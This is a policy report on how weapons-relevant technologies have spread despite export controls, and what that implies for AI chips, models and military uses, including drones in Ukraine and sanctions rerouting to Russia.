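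Kroenig used a Cox model to estimate how sensitive nuclear assistance changed a country's chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in a given year. The model controlled for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and type of government. Assistance was associated with a 711 per cent increase in that chance, or 338 per cent among the 18 countries that already had a weapons programme. The lower figure is probably the better guide to the effect of the assistance itself, because suppliers may have chosen to help countries that already wanted the bomb.

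Both figures rest on very few events. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive help. North Korea, another recipient, tested a bomb in 2006. The other eight recipients, including Japan, Brazil and Egypt, have not built one. The result held when Kroenig removed China, Israel and Pakistan from the data one at a time, but the classification of countries is debatable. Kroenig writes that Egypt failed because suppliers turned it down, yet his table lists French help with reprocessing in 1980. A country's own industrial capacity had a much larger effect than foreign help, multiplying the hazard by about 31.

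In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) argued that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raises the risk of nuclear proliferation, especially in countries that face security threats. He based this on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a civilian reactor that Canada had supplied (Council on Foreign Relations, *Iran's Nuclear Program*).

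Fuhrmann's doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), contains an earlier version of the analysis, in which he found that each additional agreement raised the hazard of starting a weapons programme by 11 per cent. In several models this result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 per cent. He also wrote that Argentina's hazard rose by 88 per cent as its agreements went from 15 to 23. That figure adds 11 per cent for each of the eight agreements, but effects in a Cox model multiply, so the increase should be about 130 per cent.

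Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), objected that more than 20 countries signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a reactor. Miller therefore counted power reactors instead, from 1954 to 2000, and compared how often countries with and without them started weapons programmes.

| Country's situation that year | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme |
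|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% |

The answer changes with the definition because so few weapons programmes were started. Multiplying the percentages by the number of observations gives only 15 starts, four of them in countries with a reactor running or under construction. Miller then ran nine statistical models that allowed for other differences between countries. In seven, nuclear energy was associated with fewer weapons programmes, but in none was the effect clearly different from zero. With so few cases, the tests could easily miss a real effect.

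Miller suggests two reasons why reactors might not lead to bombs. Reactors attract inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and they give a country more to lose from sanctions, since it may depend on other countries for fuel and parts.

Each of the three results measures a different kind of help, so they are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest. Selling chips to an ordinary data centre is more like supplying a power reactor, because the building is visible and the owner will want more chips later. The closest parallel to sensitive assistance would be a team of foreign engineers who stay until the customer can train advanced models by itself. According to Kroenig, Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant was fully working. The percentages can't be applied to AI, because no single event in AI corresponds to acquiring a bomb.

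### Machine tools for Soviet submarines

Strong export control systems have failed too. From 1950, the United States and its allies coordinated their sales to communist countries through the Paris-based Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) explains that members needed unanimous consent to sell a listed item unless the rules left the decision to national governments. But CoCom wasn't based on a treaty, had about a dozen permanent staff, and couldn't punish members that ignored its decisions. Each government handled its own licensing and enforcement.

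Some CoCom members did not ask for approval before exporting. In 1976 an American company applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union, and investigators found that France had already exported similar machines without consulting CoCom. France never admitted it, so CoCom refused the American sale.

The best-known breach began in 1980, when a Soviet trade organisation looked for machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers. A small Japanese trading company put it in touch with Toshiba Machine, a Toshiba subsidiary. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine supplied four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each weighed over 220 tonnes and could control nine axes of movement at once. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computers that guided them. Four smaller machines followed, disguised as drilling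 equipment.

CoCom barred sales of machines with three or more axes, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that its machines had only two axes and were for a civilian plant in Leningrad. The ministry's inspectors didn't question the application, and no official noticed that the company had shipped a different model. Wrubel recounts that Japanese and Norwegian engineers then made six trips to install the machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times. Western intelligence agencies apparently missed this until 1985. Japanese officials said an employee of the trading company had written to CoCom after failing to blackmail his colleagues, while the Pentagon said it had worked out what happened on its own.

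A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives only over spare parts and software, because the three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Japan also banned the company from exporting to communist countries for a year.

Nobody has established how much the machines helped the Soviet navy. A Pentagon official told reporters that the machines had saved the navy seven to ten years and would cost the United States $25 billion to $30 billion in new anti-submarine technology. King's College London notes that other estimates ran from $1 billion to $100 billion. The Los Angeles Times reported Toshiba's claim that the Soviets already had similar French equipment. Some Soviet submarines had become quieter in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived.

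These machines are more like chipmaking equipment than AI chips, because a milling machine can make propellers for decades. Still, a licensing office in Singapore or Washington can make the same mistake with chips as the Japanese ministry, which accepted the seller's description of the goods and their use.

It helped that few companies could supply such machines. The United States had only two governments to persuade, and a US government paper released by the CIA argued that working with them to tighten licensing would achieve more than mandatory sanctions. The looser Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom, which closed in 1994.

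### The supercomputer India built for itself

In the 1980s, the supercomputers used to forecast the weather could also help design missiles and nuclear weapons. The United States was wary of selling them to India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974, but let it buy one from the American company Cray for weather forecasting. Negotiations over another stalled over arms-control conditions, and India eventually pulled out.

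India set aside $10 million, the price of a Cray supercomputer, to develop its own supercomputers, according to a press report in *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021). Within three years its engineers had built one called PARAM. Instead of a Cray's few very fast custom processors, PARAM linked many slower ones, made by the British company Inmos, that India could buy on the open market. The American export control covered the finished supercomputer but couldn't stop a buyer from assembling one out of ordinary parts.

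According to the same report, a later PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray supercomputer that India had agreed to buy. The practical advantage was probably smaller, because such comparisons usually use peak speeds, which a machine with many processors reaches only if the program divides its work well among them. Cray complained that the US government had created a competitor.

India learned to build supercomputers, but it still relied on foreign chips. Its later PARAM machines used processors from the American companies Sun and IBM, and even the one specialised chip that India designed was made abroad, according to Computerworld's *India agency offers build-to-order supercomputer*. The more recent PARAM Siddhi-AI runs on Nvidia A100 chips.

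Repeating this with AI would be harder because American rules now cover the processors themselves, including many small ones. Linking many chips that fall below every threshold is still possible, but it takes more electricity and networking, and it requires engineers who can make the chips work together. Many recipient states lack the engineers that India had.

### Who acquired armed drones?

Armed drones spread slowly while few countries sold them and much faster once China entered the market. The Missile Technology Control Regime asks its members to refuse by default to export "Category I" systems, those that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Governments wrote that rule for missiles in 1987, but it also covered large American drones such as the Reaper, and the United States sold very few of them.

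*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, by Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (November 2020), counts three countries that had armed drones before 2011: the United States, Britain and Israel. Another 18 obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Of those, 11 bought from China, while the United States exported to just one country. China isn't a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, though it says it follows the regime's guidelines and that its export models fall just below Category I.

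Nine of the 11 countries that bought armed drones from China were not democracies when they first bought them. Overall, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones, according to an article reprinted in Majalla. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), the study behind the article, covers 1994 to 2019 and finds that security threats such as terrorism don't fully explain which countries acquired them. The gap between democracies and other states appeared only after China began exporting. This suggests that a willing supplier mattered, though autocracies may also have wanted the drones more than democracies did.

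The number of countries with armed drones depends on what counts as having them. In early 2020, the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Unarmed and Dangerous* could confirm that only 12 of the 95 countries with military drones were operating armed ones. Another 22 were buying or developing them, or had used them in the past. China's deliveries to each country were also small. SIPRI counted 220 Chinese drones delivered to 16 countries over about a decade, or 14 each on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*.

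Turkey became another big supplier with the Bayraktar TB2. Turkey belongs to the regime, but the TB2 is too small for Category I, so the presumption of refusal doesn't apply to these sales. When Turkey supplied TB2s to the government in Tripoli during Libya's civil war, it also sent pilots and training, so the buyer didn't need to already have the skills. The drone depended on a Canadian camera system. Canada cancelled the export permits in 2021 after finding that Azerbaijan had used the cameras in its war with Armenia, and Turkey replaced them with its own.

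In *Proliferated Drones*, CNAS concluded that American restraint had not significantly slowed the spread of drones, since buyers could turn to China or Israel. The United States also tried to get other exporters to accept common standards. *The world may soon be awash in advanced, lethal drones*, from the Center for Public Integrity, reports that 53 countries supported the idea in 2016, but China stayed out and the talks produced nothing. The United States later loosened its own rules.

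Facial recognition and open-weight models are in a similar position now, because a government that can't get them from an American company can get them from a Chinese one. This isn't true of the leading AI chips as long as Huawei can't export comparable ones in large numbers.

### Encryption escaped as published code

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary users strong encryption, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case.

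American companies had to weaken the encryption in software they sold abroad, often to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, which a group of computers could search through. In 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days, mostly with idle office workstations. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key, which Americans could use at home, would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long. Foreign customers could use strong, free encryption products instead of the weakened American ones.

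The rules also covered source code on disks but not in books, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe were able to scan more than 6,000 printed pages of PGP's source code and rebuild the program. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish an encryption program online, and a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licence requirement violated freedom of speech. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, so the ruling never became a lasting precedent. Another appeals court held later that year that the constitution protects source code as speech, but left open how far the government could regulate it.

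Export limits on encryption continued to cause harm after they ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak keys once required in export versions, because the software still supported them.

Published model weights spread in the same way, but the largest open-weight models need expensive chips, whereas PGP ran on any home computer. The free-speech argument may be weaker for weights than for source code, which people write themselves and read to learn how a program works. Nobody writes a file of two trillion numbers by hand or learns much from reading it.

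### Commercial spyware needs its maker

Software doesn't always spread as easily as PGP did. Spyware such as Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, breaks into a phone and copies its messages. It relies on flaws that the phone's maker doesn't know about, and it stops working when the maker fixes them. A government that buys it needs a steady supply of new flaws from the seller. A stolen copy comes without that supply, so it soon loses its value.

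In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added two kinds of surveillance technology to their export control lists: tools for working with "intrusion software", and systems that monitor internet traffic on a large scale. The intrusion entry covers the equipment and software that create, deliver or control spyware, but not the spyware itself. Otherwise someone who travelled abroad with an infected phone might have been breaking the law.

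Governments adopted these additions at different speeds. The European Union applied them from the end of 2014. BIS published a draft rule in 2015, but withdrew it after security researchers feared they would need a licence to tell a foreign colleague about a flaw. Wassenaar members narrowed the entry in 2017, and the American rule took effect only in 2022.

Adopting the Wassenaar control list didn't guarantee restraint. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence and revoked it only in 2016, after leaked files showed sales to Sudan and other repressive governments. Israel isn't a Wassenaar member but copies its lists, and its defence ministry licensed NSO's Pegasus spyware for governments that used it against journalists and opposition figures. Officials in both countries had the power to stop the sales but chose to allow them. Israel became stricter only after the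 United States put NSO on the Entity List in November 2021.

A closed AI model is similar in one respect, because its developer can withdraw the service, as Anthropic did in June 2026. This ability protects against a dangerous customer only if the company or its government wants to cut the customer off.

### Which features went with fast spread?

| Technology | Bulk | Suppliers | Skill the buyer needs | Can the buyer copy it? | Speed |
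|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | Large plant, small parts | Few designs, many workshops | High | Yes, but slowly | Decades, to a few states |
| Nine-axis milling machines | 220 tonnes each | Very few | High, but the seller sent engineers | Only with great difficulty | About three years, to one state |
| Supercomputers | Room-sized | Few for complete machines, more for processors | High | The design, but not the chips | About three years to build a substitute |
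| Armed drones | Aircraft-sized | Few, then several | Moderate, and sellers can train crews | Some states can | 18 states in nine years |
| Encryption | None | Anyone with a copy | Low | Yes, perfectly | Days to months |
| Commercial spyware | None | Dozens of companies | Low, since the seller maintains it | Not for long | Dozens of governments in about a decade |

Ease of copying seems to matter most, followed by the number of suppliers. Nothing effectively limited the spread of encryption once one person had published it, and drones spread quickly after China began to sell them. Weight made surprisingly little difference. A 220-tonne machine reached Leningrad on false paperwork, while spyware makers kept control of their products. The need for skill slowed Libya badly, but it is a weaker barrier when the seller also sends experts.

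Six technologies are too few to separate these effects. They are also famous partly because controls failed. When a buyer gives up after a refusal, there is usually no scandal to study, so these cases are poor evidence of how often controls succeed.

AI chips are like the milling machines in that only a few suppliers make them and buyers can't copy them, which makes them easier to control. However, Toshiba Machine sold eight machines, while Nvidia sells millions of chips to customers who mostly have lawful uses for them. The skill of training large models spreads more like centrifuge technology, slowly and through people, except where AI agents can now do some of the work. Published weights are like encryption, and closed models that customers use online are more like spyware.

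An AI item can also move from one group to another. Chips would begin to spread more like drones if Huawei could make enough Ascends to export in bulk, and a closed model would become as hard to control as PGP if someone leaked its weights.

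## What can recipient states' armed forces do with what they obtain?

An army can use a computer that costs a few hundred dollars to build a drone that keeps flying towards its target after jamming has cut off the pilot. It can use a few servers to sort through intelligence much faster than its analysts can. Neither requires the large clusters that governments try hardest to control. Whether the army fights better as a result also depends on its people and organisation. Most of the evidence on that comes from the United States, Russia, Ukraine and Israel, none of which is a typical recipient state.

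### Who gains from a new military technology?

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that who adopts a military innovation depends largely on how much money it takes and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, so most countries have preferred to counter them with submarines and anti-ship missiles. Nuclear weapons are expensive but need less reorganisation. Suicide bombing is cheap, yet the Provisional IRA never adopted it, which Horowitz attributes to the difficulty of changing an older, successful organisation.

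Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Training a complex model takes expensive hardware, but the finished software runs on far less and spreads more easily. Commercial demand speeds up this spread. How much an army must reorganise depends on the task. Software that sorts drone footage helps analysts do their existing job, so armies will probably adopt it early. Software that coordinates a whole battle could change which officers reach senior ranks, and current senior officers may resist it.

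The theory's weak point is that organisational capacity is hard to measure in advance. Horowitz himself warns that arguments about a military's culture can become circular, because it may be impossible to tell whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, Andrea and Mauro Gilli criticised him for using a terrorist group's age to measure its flexibility and argued that size would be a better guide.

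*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), by Andrea and Mauro Gilli, argues that military technology spreads slowly because weapons have become so complex that imitating the best ones is much harder than it was a century ago, even for a state with stolen designs. In an interview, Gady's *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), they explained that an impurity in a turbine blade or a slightly wrong cooling hole can ruin an engine, and that a perfect component may corrode because of the metal next to it. China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, and its most advanced ones were still exploding in ground tests.

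But a state doesn't have to copy technology that it can buy. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) pointed out that the Gillis say little about the arms trade. The objection is stronger for AI, because the processors for a drone are on general sale and anyone can download a capable model.

The Gillis' record on drones is mixed. In *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016), they predicted that the spread of drones would probably have no lasting effect on international stability, partly because simple countermeasures worked so well. Ukraine now uses roughly 9,000 drones a day. But they were right about the countermeasures, and jamming is the main reason both sides in Ukraine want drones that can operate without a pilot. Kreuzer's *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* reviewed ten years of evidence and found that small tactical drones had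 spread widely while the most advanced strategic ones had not. That fits both theories, although Kreuzer was assessing his own earlier forecast.

### How much computing does each task need?

Military uses of AI fall roughly into three levels: guiding a drone, analysing intelligence to support decisions, and training a frontier model.

For the first, a typical processor is Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX, a module about the size of a playing card. Nvidia first advertised it at 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes a shortcut for skipping zeros, which the US measure, TPP, excludes. Without the shortcut, it performs about 50 trillion, which gives it a TPP of 400 (50 × 8). No processor with a TPP below 1,600 falls under the US control-list entry for AI chips.

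The module has more computing power than object recognition needs. YOLOv8s, a popular free program for recognising objects, needs about 29 billion operations per image. At 30 images per second, that is 870 billion operations per second, less than 2 per cent of the module's peak. Training the program to recognise tanks also takes little computing power. Making 100 passes through a set of 100,000 pictures takes around 9 × 10¹⁷ operations, which a single H100 running at a tenth of its peak would finish in two and a half hours.

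At the second level, the same H100, running at a tenth of its peak speed, could process more than 100 live drone feeds. At that speed, it could also use a 27-billion-parameter language model to process 10,000 intercepted messages of 500 tokens each in about 45 minutes. An army would need about 24 H100s to run one of the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.

By contrast, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,500 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak throughput. The table compares each level with BIS's 12 million TPP threshold for data centres.

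| Task | Hardware | Total TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding one drone | One Jetson Orin NX | 400 | 0.003% |
| Analysing intelligence with a very large model | 24 H100s | 380,000 | 3% |
| Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | 32,500 H100s | 510 million | 43 times as much |

Reaching the threshold would take 30,000 Jetson modules, enough for 30,000 drones. The threshold also applies only to computing power that restricted companies use, so it wouldn't limit most recipient states' armies even if they needed more. The five-country licence matters more at the second level because it covers even a single H100. But two dozen chips are a small order, and an older or weaker chip will do much of the same work more slowly.

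Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made a similar criticism of the 10²⁶ threshold in American AI policy. They argued that it left current military uses of AI, such as surveillance and target selection, almost untouched while officials concentrated on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They proposed controlling data instead, including the personal information in commercial models' training sets. Data controls fit the first two levels better, but much of the data is already public or for sale.

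### Nvidia modules in Russian weapons

The best physical evidence of AI in weapons comes from wreckage in Ukraine. It shows that ordinary commercial parts are good enough for these weapons, and that such parts reach Russia, where Nvidia stopped selling in 2022. Russia is a restricted destination with its own arms industry, so the wreckage doesn't show what a weaker army could build.

Finding a processor doesn't prove that it was running AI, and a drone that can choose its own target may still have had a pilot. The evidence varies from one weapon to the next:

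- **V2U drone.** Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson Orin in this Russian drone, inside a Chinese-made mini-computer. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* puts the module's price at $249. The drone probably navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain, but a pilot can also fly it over a mobile phone network, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*.
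- **Shahed-136 MS.** Ukrainian forces shot down this version of the Iranian-designed drone in June 2025. It carried an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin, as Khrystoforov (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, reports. The combination suggests automatic targeting without proving it.
- **S-71 cruise missile.** Here Ukrainian intelligence says only that the Jetson "may indicate" AI, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026). The supply route is clearer. Nvidia released this model a year after it stopped selling to Russia, so the module can't be old stock. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* quotes the company as saying that many resellers offer used ones.

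The evidence is strongest for an attack on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to the New York Times investigation, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drone flew in a group of about six that gave off no radio signals, and investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator. This suggests nobody was steering, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would look the same. The code is better evidence of AI, because the modules weren't encrypted and Ukrainian experts said they could read which kinds of object the software had learned to attack.

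People still chose the target, a petrol station, and the software selected what to hit there, such as a propane tank. The drone failed to reach the station and instead struck the wall of an apartment building on its approach, exploding near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is a party to the war. They showed reporters the modules in two similar drones, but the article doesn't picture the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians.

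Ukraine is also testing drones that select their own targets. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that ten autonomous quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in a test two years earlier. There is no other evidence for the claim, and the manufacturer has a commercial interest in it.

### Targeting in Israel, Ukraine and India

Decision-support software leaves no wreckage to examine, so evidence of its use comes mostly from testimony and company records. Israel is the best-documented case outside the great powers. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military said Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence. Khlaaf and colleagues note that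 Lavender and a related system, Gospel, are not general-purpose models, so Israel didn't need a frontier model for either.

Israel's military also rented AI. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been just before the October 2023 attack. Officers used the models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, which they could check against their own targeting systems. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli unit over the mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls.

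The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes how Ukraine used software from the American company Palantir to combine satellite images with classified intelligence during the liberation of Kherson in 2022. India can buy AI chips without the new licence. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni said in October 2025 that the Indian army had used AI to combine intelligence and identify threats during the conflict with Pakistan that May. His account shows that the army had the software, but outsiders can't check how much it helped.

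### Drones in Libya and Sudan

In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that forces allied with Libya's government in Tripoli had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020, and that the drones could attack without a data link to their operator. The panel didn't document a particular strike in which a drone selected its own target, although the episode is often described as the first autonomous attack on people. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to select the target.

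The public evidence from Sudan's civil war is about who supplied the weapons. In May 2025, Amnesty International identified fragments of Chinese-made GB50A guided bombs and concluded that the UAE had almost certainly re-exported them. The UAE denies arming either side. The fragments don't show that AI played a part, because although drones can drop these bombs, a guided bomb can follow a laser beam without AI. A drone with a human pilot can do just as much harm as one that uses AI, and arms embargoes cover drones regardless of their software.

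### What the US Army's failures suggest

Obtaining AI technology does not ensure that armed forces can use it. Even the United States, which has more money and better chips than any recipient state, has had trouble adopting autonomous drones. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes eight barriers: technical limits, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration and human oversight. Steckler is a former Army aviation officer whose squadron took part in one of the failures.

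From 2014 the US Army paired its Apache helicopters with an older drone, the Shadow. The drone took too long to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that the Apache could handle, and the pilots were too busy to manage it. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. The Army kept the programme until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because officers had no good way to report that it wasn't working.

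A second programme, Replicator, was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 but delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine, where most disposable drones cost less than $1,000.

Even successful software can move the bottleneck elsewhere. According to Steckler, AI raised the number of targets that American forces could process from fewer than 100 a day to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, they struck more than 13,000, or about 340 a day. Aircraft, munitions and decisions about what to hit presumably limited the pace of strikes, and Steckler judges that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success.

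Not all of these barriers apply to a smaller army. It may have no helicopter pilots defending their status and no ban on cheap Chinese components. Ukraine cut its approval time for new drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. But Ukraine was fighting for survival, and it still had to train more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. A peacetime army with few engineers could have less bureaucracy than the Pentagon and still lack the people to repair the drones, update the software and label the training images.

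If the Zaporizhzhia findings are right, Steckler's statement that every unmanned system still needs a pilot is already out of date. His broader point is better supported, since the drone in those findings hit the wrong building.

### Have the costs fallen for small states?

The Belfer Center paper argues that general-purpose models have lowered the barrier for smaller economies, which can license a model instead of paying to train one. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) expects that military spending and a possible shift to cheaper open models will help smaller powers catch up.

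The evidence on drones suggests that AI guidance makes it cheaper to hit a target. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for $300. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, though their precision remains low. If a drone costs $500, adding the module would cut the average cost of each drone that gets through from about $3,300 to less than $1,100, assuming success rates of 15 and 75 per cent. Better navigation may also reduce the skill that a pilot needs, which would lower the organisational barrier in Horowitz's theory as well as the financial one.

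Simple weapons are also easier to copy than the jets the Gillis studied. The American company SpektreWorks, which may have as few as fifteen employees, reverse-engineered the Iranian Shahed drone and had its version in combat less than a year after winning a $30 million contract. SpektreWorks could draw on American suppliers and engineers, so a recipient state might take longer.

The case is weaker for intelligence analysis. A defence ministry that can afford the servers still needs satellite images, intercepted messages and analysts who can spot the model's mistakes. Costs also grow with use, and Steckler reports that Ukraine's mix of Western cloud services and its own data centres is already under strain. Bego doesn't assess how useful AI is on the battlefield and calls the paper's conclusions speculative. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, say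 that armed forces worldwide are adopting AI rapidly, but the two wars they cite are in Gaza and Ukraine. Records of how often a downloaded model found the right targets for a less experienced army would be much better evidence that the barrier has fallen.

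## How much does weak or uneven enforcement change the flow?

A buyer in a restricted destination can often choose which country to route its chips through. If one transit state starts checking shipments properly, the buyer may give up, pay more or switch to a neighboring country. Russia's imports since 2022 are the best evidence of how buyers respond, because many more countries report that trade than report on AI chips.

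### A buyer with two routes

Suppose a server costs $100,000 where it is on open sale, and a buyer can bring it through either of two transit states, A or B. All the numbers in this example are invented. Middlemen charge a fee, customs officers seize some shipments, and each month of delay costs the buyer $5,000. A buyer who loses a shipment has to pay for another, so:

cost per delivered server = (price + fee) ÷ (1 − chance of seizure) + cost of delay

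Shipping through A involves a $20,000 fee, a 5 per cent chance of seizure and a one-month delivery time. A delivered server therefore costs 120,000 ÷ 0.95 + 5,000, or about $131,000. Shipping through B involves a $30,000 fee, a 10 per cent chance of seizure and a two-month delivery time. A delivered server then costs about $154,000, so everyone uses A.

Suppose that 100 buyers want one server each, and that their maximum prices run from $101,000 to $200,000 in steps of $1,000. At $131,000, 69 of them buy. If A starts seizing 30 per cent of shipments, the cost through A rises to $176,000, and the number who still buy depends on B.

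| Situation | Route used | Cost per delivered server | Servers delivered | Servers seized in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A checks lightly | A | $131,000 | 69 | 4 |
| A checks strictly, B is slow and expensive | B | $154,000 | 46 | 0 |
| A checks strictly, B is nearly as good as A was | B | $134,000 | 66 | 0 |
| A and B both seize 30 per cent | A | $176,000 | 24 | 10 |

A's strict checks cut deliveries by a third when B is a poor substitute. When B is a good substitute, with a $20,000 fee, a 7 per cent chance of seizure and a one-month delay, the same checks cut deliveries by only 4 per cent.

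The effect on deliveries also depends on how much buyers need the servers. If all 100 buyers would pay $250,000, none of these checks would reduce deliveries, though they would make each server more expensive. An army at war would probably be more willing to pay that price than a start-up.

The example leaves out the time needed to set up a new route. It also leaves out banks and server makers, which serve many routes at once, so pressure on them can raise the cost through A and B together. Funke and Wende (2025) built a much fuller trade model of sanctions on Russia, but they treat all transit countries as a single bloc, so they can study rerouting in general but not movement from one transit state to another.

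### How much reached Russia through its neighbours?

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, the United States and their partners banned exports of many goods to Russia. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures, so economists rely on other countries' reported exports to Russia.

*The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) compares exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which share a customs union with Russia, with exports to the rest of the world before and after the sanctions. It also compares sanctioned goods with other goods, because Kazakhstan, for example, might have been importing more of everything. European and British exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by 30 per cent relative to other goods.

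With American exports included, the increase was $4.3 billion between March and December 2022, less than a tenth of the fall in direct exports of such goods to Russia. For some products, though, rerouting could have fully replaced the lost direct exports. European and British exports of portable computers to the three neighbours rose by $115 million, while direct exports to Russia fell by $49 million.

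Many of the goods never reached the neighbours. A follow-up paper, *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024), compared what European countries recorded sending with what the three neighbours recorded receiving. About half of the abnormal exports were missing from the neighbours' records, presumably because they had stayed in Russia on the way. Stricter customs checks in Kyrgyzstan could not have stopped goods that never got there. The EU had more power to stop them, and in February 2023 it restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia. The missing trade in those goods then declined somewhat relative to other goods, but it didn't end.

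Only some of the extra trade was evasion. When a German company leaves the Russian market, a Turkish one may sell more of its own products there. *Dodging Trade Sanctions?* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner, 2025) tries to separate evasion from this kind of replacement by comparing "Russia-friendly" countries, including China and Turkey, with neutral ones that were just as free to trade with Russia. The comparison uses the Common High Priority list, which covers electronics, bearings, machine tools and other goods that Russia needs for its weapons. After the invasion, the chance that a country exported a given product on the list to Russia rose by 20 percentage points more for friendly countries than for neutral ones.

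Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan also report re-exports, which are more direct evidence. Their chance of re-exporting battlefield goods to Russia was 13.5 percentage points higher than expected in 2022 but only 1.7 points higher in 2023. The drop is consistent with successful enforcement, but some of the trade may have moved to countries that don't report re-exports, since Western countries became slightly more likely to supply the Russia-friendly group as a whole in 2023.

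China matters far more than any of these neighbours. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a Kyiv School of Economics study (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), found that the total value of Russia's imports of battlefield goods fell by more than half for an extended period. China now supplies about three-quarters of what remains. European components take different routes. The German institute ifo puts Turkey's share at 36 per cent, China's at 23, Hong Kong's at 16 and the UAE's at 10 (reported by Eunews, 2026).

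### What happened to prices?

If a route becomes riskier, buyers should pay more. Russia's prices did rise, but the size of the increase depends on the comparison. In the next edition of the Kyiv tracker, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) found that by 2025 Russia was paying about 300 per cent more than China's other customers for battlefield goods from China. The premium over world prices, counting all of Russia's suppliers, was below 50 per cent for most of the war.

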